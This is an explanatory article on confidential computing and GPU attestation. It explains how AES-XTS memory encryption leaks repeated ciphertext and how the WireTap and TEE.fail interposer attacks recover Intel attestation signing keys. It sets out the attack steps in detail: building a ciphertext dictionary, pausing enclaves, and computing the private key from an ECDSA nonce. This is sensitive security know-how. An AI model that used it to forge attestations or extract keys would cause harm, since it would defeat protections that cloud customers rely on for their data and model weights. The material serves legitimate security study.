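# Physical-access attacks on confidential computing and GPU attestation

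## Confidential computing and remote attestation in outline

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that protect data while a processor is working on it, even from the people who administer the machine. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but a program normally has to decrypt data before computing on it, and anyone with enough control over the computer can then read it. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell server chips that try to prevent this. The chips can also issue an attestation, which is a signed statement, traceable to the chip vendor, of what hardware and software is running. A remote user can then check the protection before relying on it. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, a summary of research that broke several of these systems, customers have used these systems to run confidential cryptocurrency transactions, train proprietary AI models and protect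 end-to-end encrypted chats.

### Running code on someone else's machine

Suppose a company has trained a large AI model and wants to run it on a rented server. Nearly all of the model's value is in its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone who copies them has the model. *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*, an explainer on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, gives the example of a model that took hundreds of millions' worth of compute to train and runs in a data centre its owner has never visited.

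On an ordinary cloud server, this customer has no technical defence against the operator. The server runs a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Whoever controls the hypervisor, whether an administrator or an intruder, can read and write everything in a virtual machine's memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, lists what cloud providers offer instead: background checks, access audits and network segmentation. These are rules about how staff behave, and they do not reduce the hypervisor's access to the weights.

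A trusted execution environment (TEE) takes some of that access away. It is a region of a processor and its memory that the hardware shields from the machine's own operating system and administrator. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the processor blocks other software from reaching the region, and in many designs an engine inside the chip also encrypts the region's memory. The operator should no longer be able to read the weights, or to alter the customer's program without detection, but still decides when the program runs and can stop it at any moment. Vendors don't promise availability, because no chip can guarantee it against someone who controls the power.

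TEEs come in two sizes, and the smaller protects a single program. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) do this by running the program in what Intel calls an enclave. The operating system treats an enclave as part of an ordinary application, with no special privileges, but cannot read its contents. *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) explains that enclaves occupy a reserved portion of main memory, and that the processor encrypts their contents before writing them there, so the data is readable only inside the processor package. The customer has to trust little code, but someone usually has to adapt the program to run in an enclave.

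A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). The customer can move an existing system into a CVM largely unchanged, but must trust everything in it, including the operating system, whose flaws are as exploitable inside a CVM as anywhere else. For someone who wants to serve a large model, a CVM is the natural choice. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe a general move from enclaves on PC hardware to CVMs on server processors, and note that the vendors weakened the memory encryption along the way. Intel still makes SGX for servers, and TDX depends on an SGX enclave for its attestation.

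### One attestation, step by step

Nothing described so far would stop a dishonest operator from accepting the customer's weights, starting an ordinary virtual machine without these protections, and reporting that they are on. Attestation is meant to let the customer detect this.

The standard vocabulary comes from the IETF's *RFC 9334*, an architecture document from the body that writes internet standards. The machine under examination is the attester, and it produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises the evidence. The relying party is whoever acts on the result. In the example the rented server is the attester and the customer is the relying party; the customer can also act as verifier or hand that job to a service. The exchange then runs roughly like this:

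1. Load. The customer sends the operator an image of the virtual machine, containing an operating system and the software that will run the model. The hypervisor loads it into protected memory. The image contains no weights and no passwords, so it does not matter that the operator can read it.

2. Measure. As the image loads, the hardware computes a measurement of it. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if even one bit of the input changes. On AMD chips a small separate processor on the same piece of silicon, the AMD Secure Processor, does this work, and the hypervisor cannot see into it. An operator who slips a backdoor into the image therefore changes the measurement.

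3. Sign. The hardware puts the measurement into a report, together with details such as firmware versions, and signs the report with a private key that only a genuine chip should have. AMD derives its key from fuses set during manufacture. On Intel's TEEs the signed document that goes to the remote party is a quote. Two further items usually go into the report before signing: a random number that the customer has just sent, which stops the operator from reusing an old report, and a public key that the software in the TEE has just generated.

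4. Check the certificate chain. A valid signature shows only that somebody's key signed the report. To learn whose, the customer follows a chain of certificates, each vouching for the key below it, up to a root certificate belonging to Intel or AMD. (Intel's chain passes through a key unique to each processor.) If the chain holds, the customer compares the measurement with the value expected for the image sent in step 1, and checks that the firmware is recent enough.

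5. Release a secret. The customer has meanwhile uploaded the weights in encrypted form. Now the customer takes the decryption key for the weights, encrypts it with the public key from the report, and sends it. Only the software inside the TEE can open that message, so only that software can decrypt the weights.

The customer takes the risk at the last step, because the operator has nothing worth stealing until then and the customer cannot recall the weights afterwards. ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, therefore holds that software should tie the decryption of sensitive data cryptographically to attestation. It adds that mature tools for doing so are still lacking, which suggests that some deployments have the hardware protection but don't use attestation properly. The industry's own association, the Confidential Computing Consortium, takes a compatible view in *3 Degrees of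 Confidential Computing* (2026), which states that the benefits grow as a customer integrates the technology more deeply into a workload.

After step 4, the customer knows that a key the vendor vouches for has signed a report containing the expected measurement. If the key has never left the chip, the customer can conclude that a genuine TEE is running their image. The image may still have bugs, because a measurement identifies software without assessing how well it behaves. The customer also can't tell from the report where the machine is or which company owns it, and, as Sakurai points out, ordinary attestation cannot prove which organisation manages it. If somebody has copied the key, the customer knows hardly anything, because whoever holds the key can sign a report containing the expected measurement regardless of what is running.

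(A server that runs a large model will usually contain Nvidia GPUs as well, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. They issue an attestation of their own, which the customer has to check alongside the processor's.)

### The wires between processor and memory

The processor is a single package in a socket on the server's main circuit board. Its built-in memory, the cache, is very fast but typically holds only tens to hundreds of megabytes on a server chip. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so most of the data has to be stored elsewhere, and it generally passes through the server's main memory on its way to or from the GPUs.

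Main memory consists of memory modules, which are small circuit boards of memory chips that plug into slots near the processor. The memory bus is the set of electrical connections between the modules and the processor. It carries the address the processor wants, a command to read or write, and the data itself. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues spied on SGX enclaves by recording only the addresses, which the hardware did not encrypt. The pattern of addresses revealed what the enclave was doing. Their attack had to cope with the processor's cache, because data already held there does not cross the bus.

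Memory modules sit in slots so that technicians can replace them, which also makes the memory bus easy to reach. An attacker can insert an interposer, a circuit board that goes between a module and its slot, without opening a chip. The server then starts up as usual while the interposer records or alters the signals. *YAVIN* (2026), a proposal for secure computation inside memory, names two other dangers for data outside the processor. One is active tampering, which an interposer can also perform. The other is cold-boot extraction, in which an attacker reads memory chips that have kept their contents for a short time after losing power.

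Vendors address these risks with encryption. In AMD's design, as Asad and colleagues draw it, the trust boundary follows the edge of the processor chip. The cores, caches and memory controller are inside it, while the memory modules and bus are outside, along with the hypervisor. A person with an interposer therefore sees encrypted data. Yet Asad and colleagues also place memory-bus interposition outside what SEV-SNP is meant to withstand. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a vendor can encrypt traffic on an untrusted bus without claiming that the encryption protects against someone who watches or manipulates the bus while the machine runs. How much it does protect depends on the kind of encryption, and server chips use a fairly limited kind.

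### Three attackers

Whether a TEE is adequate for the customer's weights depends mostly on who might want them and what that person can reach.

TEE designers have mainly considered an attacker who controls the server's software but never touches the hardware. According to Asad and colleagues, a hostile hypervisor can read and write any of the host's memory, decide which physical memory backs the customer's virtual machine, pause and snapshot that machine, and impersonate its devices. On a conventional server, this amounts to total control. A TEE is supposed to protect the virtual machine even from this attacker, and it is a real but imperfect improvement. Researchers have chained firmware flaws on first-generation SEV-SNP chips to extract the secret behind their attestation keys and forge reports, and leaks through timing and shared caches remain a concern on all SEV-SNP chips.

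Other attackers have only brief access to the machine. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the 2025 work took place, gives data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as examples, and warns that its attack leaves no trace. However, physical access alone is usually not enough. AMD's security bulletin *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) concerns attackers who have both privileged control of the software and access to the motherboard. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) relays an account of another attack that also involves a compromised operating system kernel. For such attacks, a technician would need an accomplice or an earlier break-in. A short visit can still do lasting damage if the visitor steals a cryptographic key.

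The attacker may also own the machine. An owner has both administrator and physical access, can work unobserved for months, and can ruin a few processors while learning how to carry out the attack. Sakurai's threat model assumes this attacker, who compromises a machine at home and then presents it to the customer as one in a reputable company's data centre. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that are exposed to such attackers because anyone may join, from any location, by showing a valid attestation. Proposals for chip governance, which would use features of AI chips to check or enforce rules on where the chips are and what they compute, can face the same difficulty because the suspected rule-breaker may be the chip's lawful owner.

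The cloud customer's position is in between. The company that runs the hypervisor usually also houses the server. Asad and colleagues observe that under SEV-SNP's threat model, this company is untrusted as hypervisor operator but trusted as physical host. That trust may be reasonable for a large provider with locked halls, separate teams and a reputation to lose, but it depends on people and buildings, which none of the five steps above checks. Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, which in effect leaves this check to the customer.

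### What researchers showed in 2025

In the autumn of 2025, academic teams published three attacks that use interposers. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a board costing less than 50 euros to defeat both Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP; AMD's bulletin on it is dated 30 September. On 2 October, Underhill reported in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (2025) that WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, had extracted cryptographic keys from SGX. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. On 28 October, largely the same group behind WireTap published TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5 and therefore affects current server processors, including those with TDX. Chuang and colleagues estimated that their equipment cost under $1,000, while earlier work had implied about $170,000. They took attestation keys from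 Intel machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, and extracted signing keys from a CVM on a recent AMD chip. They also ran GPU workloads without TEE protection while passing Nvidia's attestation with a report from another computer. Intel and AMD replied the same day that such physical attacks are out of scope, in Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

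## How servers encrypt memory, and what that encryption omits

The memory encryption in current Intel and AMD servers works well against someone who sees the contents of memory once, for instance by stealing a memory module, but much less well against someone who watches the memory bus for a while or writes to it. The encryption method causes this limitation, which Intel had described in print by 2021.

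### Masking, encrypting and masking again

Intel's servers and AMD's recent ones encrypt memory with AES-XTS. AES is a standard cipher that takes a 16-byte block of data and a secret key, and returns 16 bytes that look random to anyone without the key. If a chip used AES alone, a block of zeros would turn into the same 16 bytes everywhere in memory, and anyone reading the encrypted memory could see which blocks were equal. AES-XTS prevents this by making the result also depend on the block's location in memory.

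The work happens in an engine on the processor chip, in the path between the caches and the memory bus. For each block the engine computes a mask called the tweak. As Intel (2026) describes it in a technical paper on memory protection, the engine gets the tweak by encrypting the block's physical address with a separate key. It then masks the data with the tweak, encrypts the result, and masks it again:

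C = E(P XOR T) XOR T

Here P is the original data (the plaintext), T is the tweak, E is AES encryption under the memory key, and C is the ciphertext that goes out on the bus. XOR compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. XORing with the same mask twice restores the original, so the engine can undo each XOR when it reads the block back.

Suppose a program writes three times to one address:

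1. It writes all zeros. XORing zeros with T leaves T unchanged, so the ciphertext is E(T) XOR T.
2. It writes all ones. XORing ones with T flips every bit of T. The input to AES is now different, so the ciphertext is different too.
3. It writes all zeros again. The ciphertext is again E(T) XOR T.

The two writes of zeros produce identical ciphertext because nothing in the formula changes with time. Encryption that always gives the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address under the same key is called deterministic. Chuang and colleagues illustrated this property in TDX with the same sequence of zeros, ones and zeros.

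Zeros at a different address would give a different ciphertext, since T would differ. A single snapshot of memory therefore reveals very little, but someone who takes many snapshots can see when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier value. Memory traffic moves in 64-byte cache lines, each made up of four separately encrypted blocks, and an observer can tell which of the four changed. If the program writes only a few possible values to an address, an observer who matches each ciphertext to its value can read that address from then on. WireTap and TEE.fail used such ciphertext-to-value dictionaries to recover attestation keys.

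According to Asad and colleagues, AMD moved from 128-bit keys on its Milan server chips to 256-bit keys on the later Genoa chips, and from AES-XEX to the closely related AES-XTS. The longer key is harder to guess, but the ciphertext still repeats. Wilke, in a dissertation on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, showed that an attacker can learn about the data just by watching such ciphertexts for changes.

### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

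"Encrypted memory" suggests a single guarantee, but a program needs three separate ones from its memory.

Confidentiality means that an outsider cannot learn the data. Deterministic encryption provides it only in part, because an outsider can still recognise repeats.

AES-XTS does not provide integrity, which is the processor's ability to detect that someone has altered the data. An attacker who overwrites a block of ciphertext with random bits cannot choose what those bits will decrypt to, and the result is usually garbage. However, the engine still decrypts the block and passes the result to the program.

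Freshness means that memory returns the latest value written. A replay attack breaks freshness by putting back older data. For example, a program might lock an account after five wrong passwords and keep the count in memory. An attacker can record the ciphertext when the count is zero and restore it after every fourth wrong attempt. The old ciphertext still decrypts correctly because the address and key have not changed, so the count never reaches five.

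*A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) explains why attestation also depends on freshness. Without it, an attacker could load a forged enclave, record its encrypted code, load the genuine enclave, and then replace the genuine code with the recorded code. The processor would still report the identity of the genuine enclave while running the forged one.

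The table shows which protections each system provides against an attacker on the memory bus. "Client SGX" is the version Intel sold in PC processors, and "server SGX" is the later version for large servers.

| System | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client SGX | Yes, though addresses are visible | Yes | Yes |
| Server SGX | Partial: repeats are visible | No, unless the chip offers the optional code and it is on | No |
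| TDX, basic mode | Partial: repeats are visible | No | No |
| TDX with optional authentication code | Partial: repeats are visible | Yes, with a short code | No |
| SEV-SNP | Partial: repeats are visible | No | No |

The server rows look better if the attacker controls only software. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Intel engineers that first appeared in March 2021, lists confidentiality, integrity and freshness for server SGX against software attacks. Against hardware attacks it lists only confidentiality, with a footnote that the encryption helps only if the adversary sees the ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data.

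The difference arises because servers enforce much of this protection through access checks inside the processor. On AMD chips, the processor keeps a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory (usually 4 kilobytes) and the address where the page should appear to that machine. If the hypervisor tries to write to a protected page, or swaps one page for another, the processor raises a fault. According to Asad and colleagues, this guarantees that a virtual machine reading a private page gets either what it last wrote or an error. Intel's servers mark each protected cache line with an ownership bit and return a fixed dummy value to outside software that tries to read it. An interposer bypasses all of these checks because it acts on the signals after the processor has approved a request.

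AMD's ciphertext hiding has the same limitation. With this feature on, the memory controller blocks the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext, so the hypervisor can no longer look for repeats. But the ciphertext still crosses the bus, where Chuang and colleagues read it on a chip that supports the feature. Asad and colleagues describe the hardware as having closed this leak, which is fair only for attacks from the hypervisor.

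### The engine Intel used on PCs

Client SGX had stronger protection, and its design shows what server chips would have to do to match it. As Gueron describes it, the engine keeps a 56-bit version counter for every cache line and advances it at each write. To encrypt a block, the engine runs AES on a combination of the address, the block's position in the line and the current version, then XORs the result with the data as a one-time mask. The three writes from the earlier example would produce three unrelated ciphertexts because each write has its own version number. Gueron estimates that exhausting a counter would take about eight years of continuous writing.

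For integrity, the engine computes a message authentication code (MAC) for each line. A MAC is a short tag computed from the data and a secret key, so an attacker who changes the data cannot work out the matching tag. The engine's MAC is 56 bits long and covers the ciphertext, the address and the version. If a tag doesn't match when the processor reads a line, the engine discards the data and locks the memory controller, and the machine has to restart with new keys.

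There are far too many counters to keep on the processor chip, so they sit in ordinary memory, where an attacker can reach them. The attacker could put back an old line together with its old tag and counter, and the three would match.

The engine detects this with an integrity tree. It packs eight version counters into one cache line and gives that line its own tag, which depends on a counter one level up. Those higher counters are also grouped in eights, and the pattern repeats up to the root, which is only 4 kilobytes and is stored on the chip. Each write advances the counters at every level above it. If an attacker restores an old version number, its line fails the check because the counter above has advanced. Restoring that counter as well makes the check fail one level higher, and the attacker cannot change the root.

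Gueron estimated that a forger who guessed tags, restarting the machine after each failure, would need about two million years on average, even at an unrealistically fast one millisecond per attempt. The design leaves memory addresses visible, and Gueron lists hiding them as outside its aims. Lee and colleagues used the visible addresses in their 2020 attack.

### Why the tree did not survive the move to servers

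In the configuration Gueron describes, the engine sets aside 128 megabytes of memory, of which 96 are usable. Most of the rest holds counters and tags. If the processor reads a line and none of the counters are in the engine's small cache, it has to fetch six lines from memory, while an unprotected machine would fetch only one.

Gueron measured a modest slowdown when running a Go-playing program from a standard benchmark suite inside an enclave rather than outside it. Across ten inputs, the enclave reduced performance by 2.2% to 14%, and by 5.5% on average. But Gueron chose a program that fitted entirely within the protected region, to isolate the engine's effect on performance, so the result doesn't show how much a program that needs hundreds of gigabytes would slow down.

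Johnson and colleagues explain that developers had begun to put whole applications inside enclaves, which were originally expected to need little memory. To protect more memory, the engineers could enlarge the tree's root, but the protected memory grows only in proportion to the root, and storage on the chip is expensive. They could instead add levels to the tree, each of which multiplies the protected memory by eight but adds another fetch to an uncached read.

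Protected memory eventually grew from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, according to Chuang and colleagues. Scaling Gueron's layout to a terabyte with the same 4-kilobyte root would take five more levels. An uncached read would then need eleven fetches, and the counters and tags would fill roughly 270 gigabytes. A real design would be more efficient, but these figures illustrate the problem.

Researchers have since measured better trees, but these still slow programs considerably. In *SecDDR*, Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues compared their own system, which needs no tree, with a tree that has 64 branches at each node, making it much shallower than Intel's. Their system ran 18.8% faster on average. In the most extreme case it was 190.4% faster, so the tree had cut performance to about a third of what their system achieved. The slowdown is greatest for programs that access main memory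 most often.

Intel removed the tree, the tags and the version counters, and replaced them with AES-XTS. Johnson and colleagues report that the remaining overhead is a small delay on each memory access, and they acknowledge the tradeoff between performance and security. The tradeoff was probably sensible for a cloud provider whose customers fear a compromised hypervisor, but it left the bus much more exposed than before. Sakurai notes that Intel has since discontinued the client version as well, partly for performance reasons.

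### One key for everyone, or one for each virtual machine

Chips also differ in how many keys they use. Intel's basic scheme, Total Memory Encryption (TME), encrypts all of memory with one key. The processor derives this key at startup from a secret fused into the chip and a value that changes between restarts. The multi-key version, TME-MK, can use different keys for different pages, with the key's number stored in the upper bits of the memory address.

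TDX uses TME-MK to give each virtual machine its own key. On AMD chips, the AMD Secure Processor generates a new random key for every virtual machine, even if two of them start from identical images. For server SGX, Johnson and colleagues describe a separate key for SGX memory, but all the enclaves on a machine share it. This arrangement applied to enclaves on Intel's DDR4 servers, and it also covers the enclave that TDX depends on for attestation.

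A shared key gives an attacker a convenient way to match ciphertext to plaintext. The attacker runs an enclave, writes known values to an address, and records the resulting ciphertext on the bus. If the machine later assigns the same physical memory to a victim's enclave, the attacker can look up the victim's ciphertext in the record. A separate key for each virtual machine prevents this, because the attacker's recordings were encrypted under a different key.

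Giving each virtual machine its own key does not prevent an observer from comparing ciphertexts within one virtual machine. Repeated data can still produce matching ciphertexts under the victim's key, and an observer who knows roughly what the software is doing can often infer some of the values. SEV-SNP uses separate keys, but Chuang and colleagues still extracted secrets from it.

### The authentication code in TDX

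TDX restores part of what Intel removed, as an option. In the basic mode, called logical integrity, each cache line has only the ownership bit, which catches software that writes to the wrong place. The other mode is cryptographic integrity. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), the processor then computes a 28-bit MAC at each write, over the ciphertext, the tweak and the ownership bit, and checks it at each read. (Intel's 2026 paper gives the length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in another.)

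The processor stores the MAC in the error-correction bits, which server memory includes for codes that detect and repair accidental faults. It already reads these bits along with the data, so the MAC adds no memory traffic. But this leaves less room for error correction, so the machine tolerates fewer memory faults, and Intel acknowledges an effect on overall reliability. An operator who cares more about uptime than about interposer attacks might reasonably leave the mode off.

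An attacker who alters a line and guesses the new MAC has a 1 in 2^28 chance of being right, or about 1 in 268 million. After a wrong guess, TDX can shut down the virtual machine for good. If restarting it took one minute, the attacker would need about 500 years on average to guess correctly. Using a thousand machines could reduce that to six months, but a correct guess would usually yield a line of garbage, since the attacker still can't choose what the altered ciphertext decrypts to.

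The MAC therefore makes tampering difficult. Intel recommends the mode as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and offers it on fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 models with performance cores.

However, the MAC does not provide freshness. It covers no counter, so an old line still matches its old MAC, and an attacker who restores both together passes the check. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues describe this weakness for memory MACs in general. The attack requires an interposer that can capture and replay the error-correction bits as well as the data, which is considerably harder to build than one that only redirects addresses.

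The message authentication code (MAC) adds no secrecy. The processor computes it from the ciphertext after encryption, so the ciphertext on the bus is the same as it would be without the MAC. When the same value is written to the same address again, both the ciphertext and the MAC repeat, because all of the MAC's inputs are the same. Listening to the bus also never causes a MAC check to fail.

### Possible repairs and their costs

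The direct way to prevent repeated ciphertext is randomised encryption, which mixes a never-repeated value into every write. Client SGX used its version counters for this. A 56-bit counter for each 64-byte line would take up about 11% extra memory, and the processor would have to fetch the counters. The counters would also need protection, because an attacker who can restore an old one can make the engine reuse a one-time mask on different data. XORing the two ciphertexts then cancels the mask and leaves the XOR of the data. Randomised encryption of this kind therefore needs the tree, or some substitute for it, to ensure that the counters are fresh.

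Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues propose a substitute called SecDDR, in which the processor and the memory module each keep a count of the transfers between them. On a write, the processor uses its count to encrypt the MAC before sending it over the bus, and the module uses its matching count to decrypt the MAC and store it. On a read, the module encrypts the MAC and the processor decrypts it. If an attacker records a transfer and replays it later, the count has changed, so the MAC decrypts to the wrong value and the processor detects the replay. Another encrypted check lets the module detect a write that an attacker has diverted to a different address, which would otherwise leave old data at the intended one. In the paper's tests, SecDDR performed within 1% of a system with AES-XTS and no replay protection.

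SecDDR slows programs very little, but it needs new logic in some of the memory chips. Processor makers and memory makers would both have to adopt it, and existing modules would not work with it. SecDDR also leaves confidentiality to whatever encryption the processor already uses. With AES-XTS, it would block replay, but repeated ciphertext would remain as visible as before. Using counter-based encryption instead would address both problems, but it was noticeably slower than AES-XTS in the paper's evaluation.

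Chip makers could instead put the memory inside the processor package, leaving no slot for an interposer. An attacker would then have to open the package and tap connections at most a few micrometres wide while keeping the system running. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues consider such attacks so much harder that they exclude them from their threat model. But a package has limited room, and the server's owner could not add memory later or replace a faulty module. The approach suits a machine with a fixed and fairly small amount of memory better than a general-purpose server with a terabyte or more.

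Software can help a little in the meantime. A program can mix a new random number into a secret each time it writes the secret to memory, so that the ciphertext changes. But developers would have to rewrite every program that handles secrets, and the extra computation would slow each program down.

None of the hardware fixes can be applied to processors already in use. Intel and AMD fix many flaws by updating microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. But the encryption engine is a circuit in the direct path of the data, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change it. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers also confirmed that software and firmware updates cannot fix the weakness they exploited.

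As of early October 2026, neither Intel nor AMD appears to have announced a server processor with randomised encryption, or with freshness for all its memory. AMD said in its bulletin on TEE.fail that it does not plan to provide mitigations. Intel's technical paper, revised in April 2026, discusses dictionary attacks and mentions that future chips may support additional encryption modes, but the three schemes it presents all use AES-XTS. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Chuang and colleagues call for more research into encryption that scales without giving up the older guarantees, and expect attacks on the memory bus to remain practical for the foreseeable future.

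## Recovering keys by reading the memory bus: WireTap and TEE.fail

WireTap and TEE.fail are passive attacks, in which an interposer records encrypted traffic between the processor and a memory module without changing it. The researchers never learned the memory encryption key. They relied on the repeats that AES-XTS leaves visible and on Intel's signing software handling one of its secrets in small pieces. Seto, Duran and colleagues (2025) presented *WireTap* at CCS, a leading computer security conference, and Asad and colleagues list TEE.fail as a paper at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

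### Which values a listener can recognise

A ciphertext dictionary works only if few values appear at the address it covers. A 16-byte block of arbitrary data has 2^128 possible values, far too many for anyone to record a ciphertext for each. At two bytes per weight, a block of model weights holds eight of them in a combination the attacker can't predict, so neither attack lets someone copy a model straight off the bus. In its announcement on TEE.fail, Intel also describes the technique as one for low-entropy data, meaning data with few possible values.

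A private signing key is a random 256-bit number, so the attacker can't look it up in a dictionary either. The researchers instead recovered it from a second number that the signing software uses once and then discards.

### From the one-time number to the signing key

Intel's attestation enclaves sign with ECDSA, a standard signature scheme that works with points on an elliptic curve. A fixed addition rule combines any two points on the curve into a third. Software can add a public point G to itself k times to get a point written kG. Computing kG from k is fast, but recovering k from kG is infeasible when the numbers are large, and the scheme's security depends on this difficulty.

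The signer keeps a private key d and publishes the point dG as the public key. To sign a message, the signer hashes it to a number h and picks a fresh random number k, the nonce. The horizontal coordinate of kG gives a number r. The signer then computes

s = (h + r·d)/k mod n

and sends r and s as the signature. Here n is a fixed public number, and "mod n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts. Dividing by k in this arithmetic means finding the number that gives h + r·d when multiplied by k.

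Anyone who receives the signed message knows h, r and s. The equation still has two unknowns, d and k, so it doesn't determine the private key by itself. An attacker who learns k can rearrange it:

d = (s·k − h)/r mod n

An example with small numbers shows how little work this takes. Suppose n = 101, r = 55, h = 20 and s = 45, and the attacker has found out that k = 12. Then s·k − h = 540 − 20 = 520, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 101. The private key d is the number for which 55 × d also leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 101. This gives d = 37, because 55 × 37 = 2,035 = 20 × 101 + 15.

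With numbers this small, the attacker could have tried all 100 possible keys. Real keys are 256 bits long, or up to 78 decimal digits, which is too long to guess. But calculating d from k takes the same few steps, and an ordinary computer finishes them almost instantly.

Cryptographers have long known that ECDSA is insecure when nonces are not kept secret and random. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026), which describes a different attack based on a processor's power consumption, explains that an attacker can recover the private key if a signer reuses a nonce, picks nonces with a bias, or leaks part of them. An attacker who has only partial leaks usually needs many signatures and more complex mathematics to combine them. WireTap and TEE.fail recover the whole nonce, k, so one signature is enough, and Intel could not solve the problem by limiting how often a key signs.

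The attacker also needs the signature itself, which is easy to get. Intel's server attestation sends the quote unencrypted, including the signature values r and s, according to Max He's *From WireTap to TEE.fail*, a technical account published by the digital-asset security company Safeheron. Intel's earlier scheme for PCs encrypted the quote.

### Why constant-time code does not help

Adding G to itself k times would take far too long for a 256-bit k. Software therefore splits k into short groups of bits, called windows, and prepares a table of small multiples of G. For each window, from left to right, it scales up a running total and adds the table entry for that window.

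With two-bit windows, the table holds 0, G, 2G and 3G. The toy nonce 12 is 00001100 in eight bits, and its windows are 00, 00, 11 and 00, or 0, 0, 3 and 0 in decimal. The software multiplies its total by four before adding each entry and ends up at 12G. Someone who knew only which four entries it had picked could recover the nonce by doing the same sum with ordinary numbers, getting 0, 0, 3 and then 3 × 4 + 0 = 12.

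Each lookup therefore reveals a few bits of the nonce to anyone who can tell which entry the software chose. Max He describes the version in Intel's cryptographic library, which uses five-bit windows with digits from −16 to 16, so each lookup has 33 possible entries. A 256-bit nonce needs about 52 lookups.

Programmers have known for years that table lookups can leak secrets. If software goes straight to the fourth entry, an observer who can see addresses learns the window. The usual protection is constant-time code, which takes the same time and touches the same addresses whatever the secret is. For a table lookup, such code can read every entry and use arithmetic to keep only the one needed, so the timing and addresses are the same for every nonce. This would have stopped an address-recording attack like the one Lee and colleagues carried out in 2020.

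But the software still has to store the chosen entry, and it generally uses the same temporary variable each time. This keeps the address fixed, as constant-time code requires. Under AES-XTS, the ciphertext at a fixed address depends only on the value, which makes the ciphertexts easier to compare. The variable's ciphertext is the same whenever two windows of the nonce are equal and changes whenever they differ.

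The points have 256-bit coordinates that look random, but there are only 33 points. All are small multiples of a public point, so the attacker can compute every one in advance for the dictionary.

### Getting the variable onto the watched wires

The attacker therefore has to record about 52 ciphertexts of one variable, but that variable could be anywhere in the server's memory. It also normally sits in the processor's cache, so accesses to it don't cross the memory bus. The attacker solves both problems with ordinary operating system privileges.

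In *Poster* (2026), a short summary of TEE.fail, Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain that Intel requires at least eight memory modules before SGX or TDX will switch on. With DDR5 memory, that means 16 channels, and their equipment could watch only one. They worked out how the processor spreads physical addresses across the modules, then changed the operating system's kernel to place the data they wanted in the watched channel. The hardware allows this because SGX lets the operating system decide which physical memory a program gets, even though SGX treats the operating system as hostile.

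Next, the attacker has to stop the enclave at the right moments. An operating system can mark any page of memory as temporarily unavailable. When the enclave next touches that page, the processor suspends it and hands control to the operating system, which would normally fetch the page and let the program continue. An attacker can use this to pause the enclave, a technique that predates WireTap and is called a controlled-channel attack. The attacker cannot look inside the suspended enclave, but can clear its data from the cache, so that the next read of the variable has to go to the memory module. By repeating this for each window, the attacker collects the ciphertexts one at a time and knows which window each belongs to.

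The attacker builds the dictionary with an enclave of their own. As Max He describes it, this enclave stores each of the 33 points in turn at the physical address that the victim's variable will later occupy, while the interposer records the ciphertexts. The attacker then starts Intel's signing enclave, gets its variable placed at that address, and requests an ordinary attestation. Every ciphertext from the signing enclave matches one of the 33 in the dictionary, because all SGX enclaves on the machine share a memory key.

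The match also requires that the ciphertext not depend on the virtual address, which the researchers checked separately. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones, and two enclaves will often have different virtual addresses for the same piece of memory. Max He reports that changing the virtual address left the ciphertext unchanged, but changing the physical address altered it. If Intel's engine had mixed the virtual address or the enclave's identity into the encryption, entries recorded in one enclave would generally have been useless against another.

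A dictionary works for only one address, and only until the machine restarts and the processor derives a new memory key. But the attacker needs it for only one signature. After looking up all the digits and assembling k, the attacker calculates the signing key d and can confirm it by computing dG and comparing the result with the public key in the certificate. Later changes to the memory key don't affect the stolen signing key.

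### What the researchers recovered from Intel machines

The WireTap team attacked SGX servers with third-generation Xeon processors and DDR4 memory. They targeted the quoting enclave, which Intel wrote to sign quotes. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Intel's status check rated the machine as fully trusted.

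In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues showed that the attack also works on newer hardware, fifth-generation Xeon processors with DDR5 memory and TDX. DDR5 runs faster than DDR4, which makes its signals harder to record, but according to the trade publication CyberInsider, each DDR5 module has two channels, which makes probing simpler. TDX gives each virtual machine its own memory key, but the separate keys didn't protect attestation, because TDX and SGX both depend on one Intel enclave, the Provisioning Certification Enclave. The researchers attacked that enclave rather than the virtual machines.

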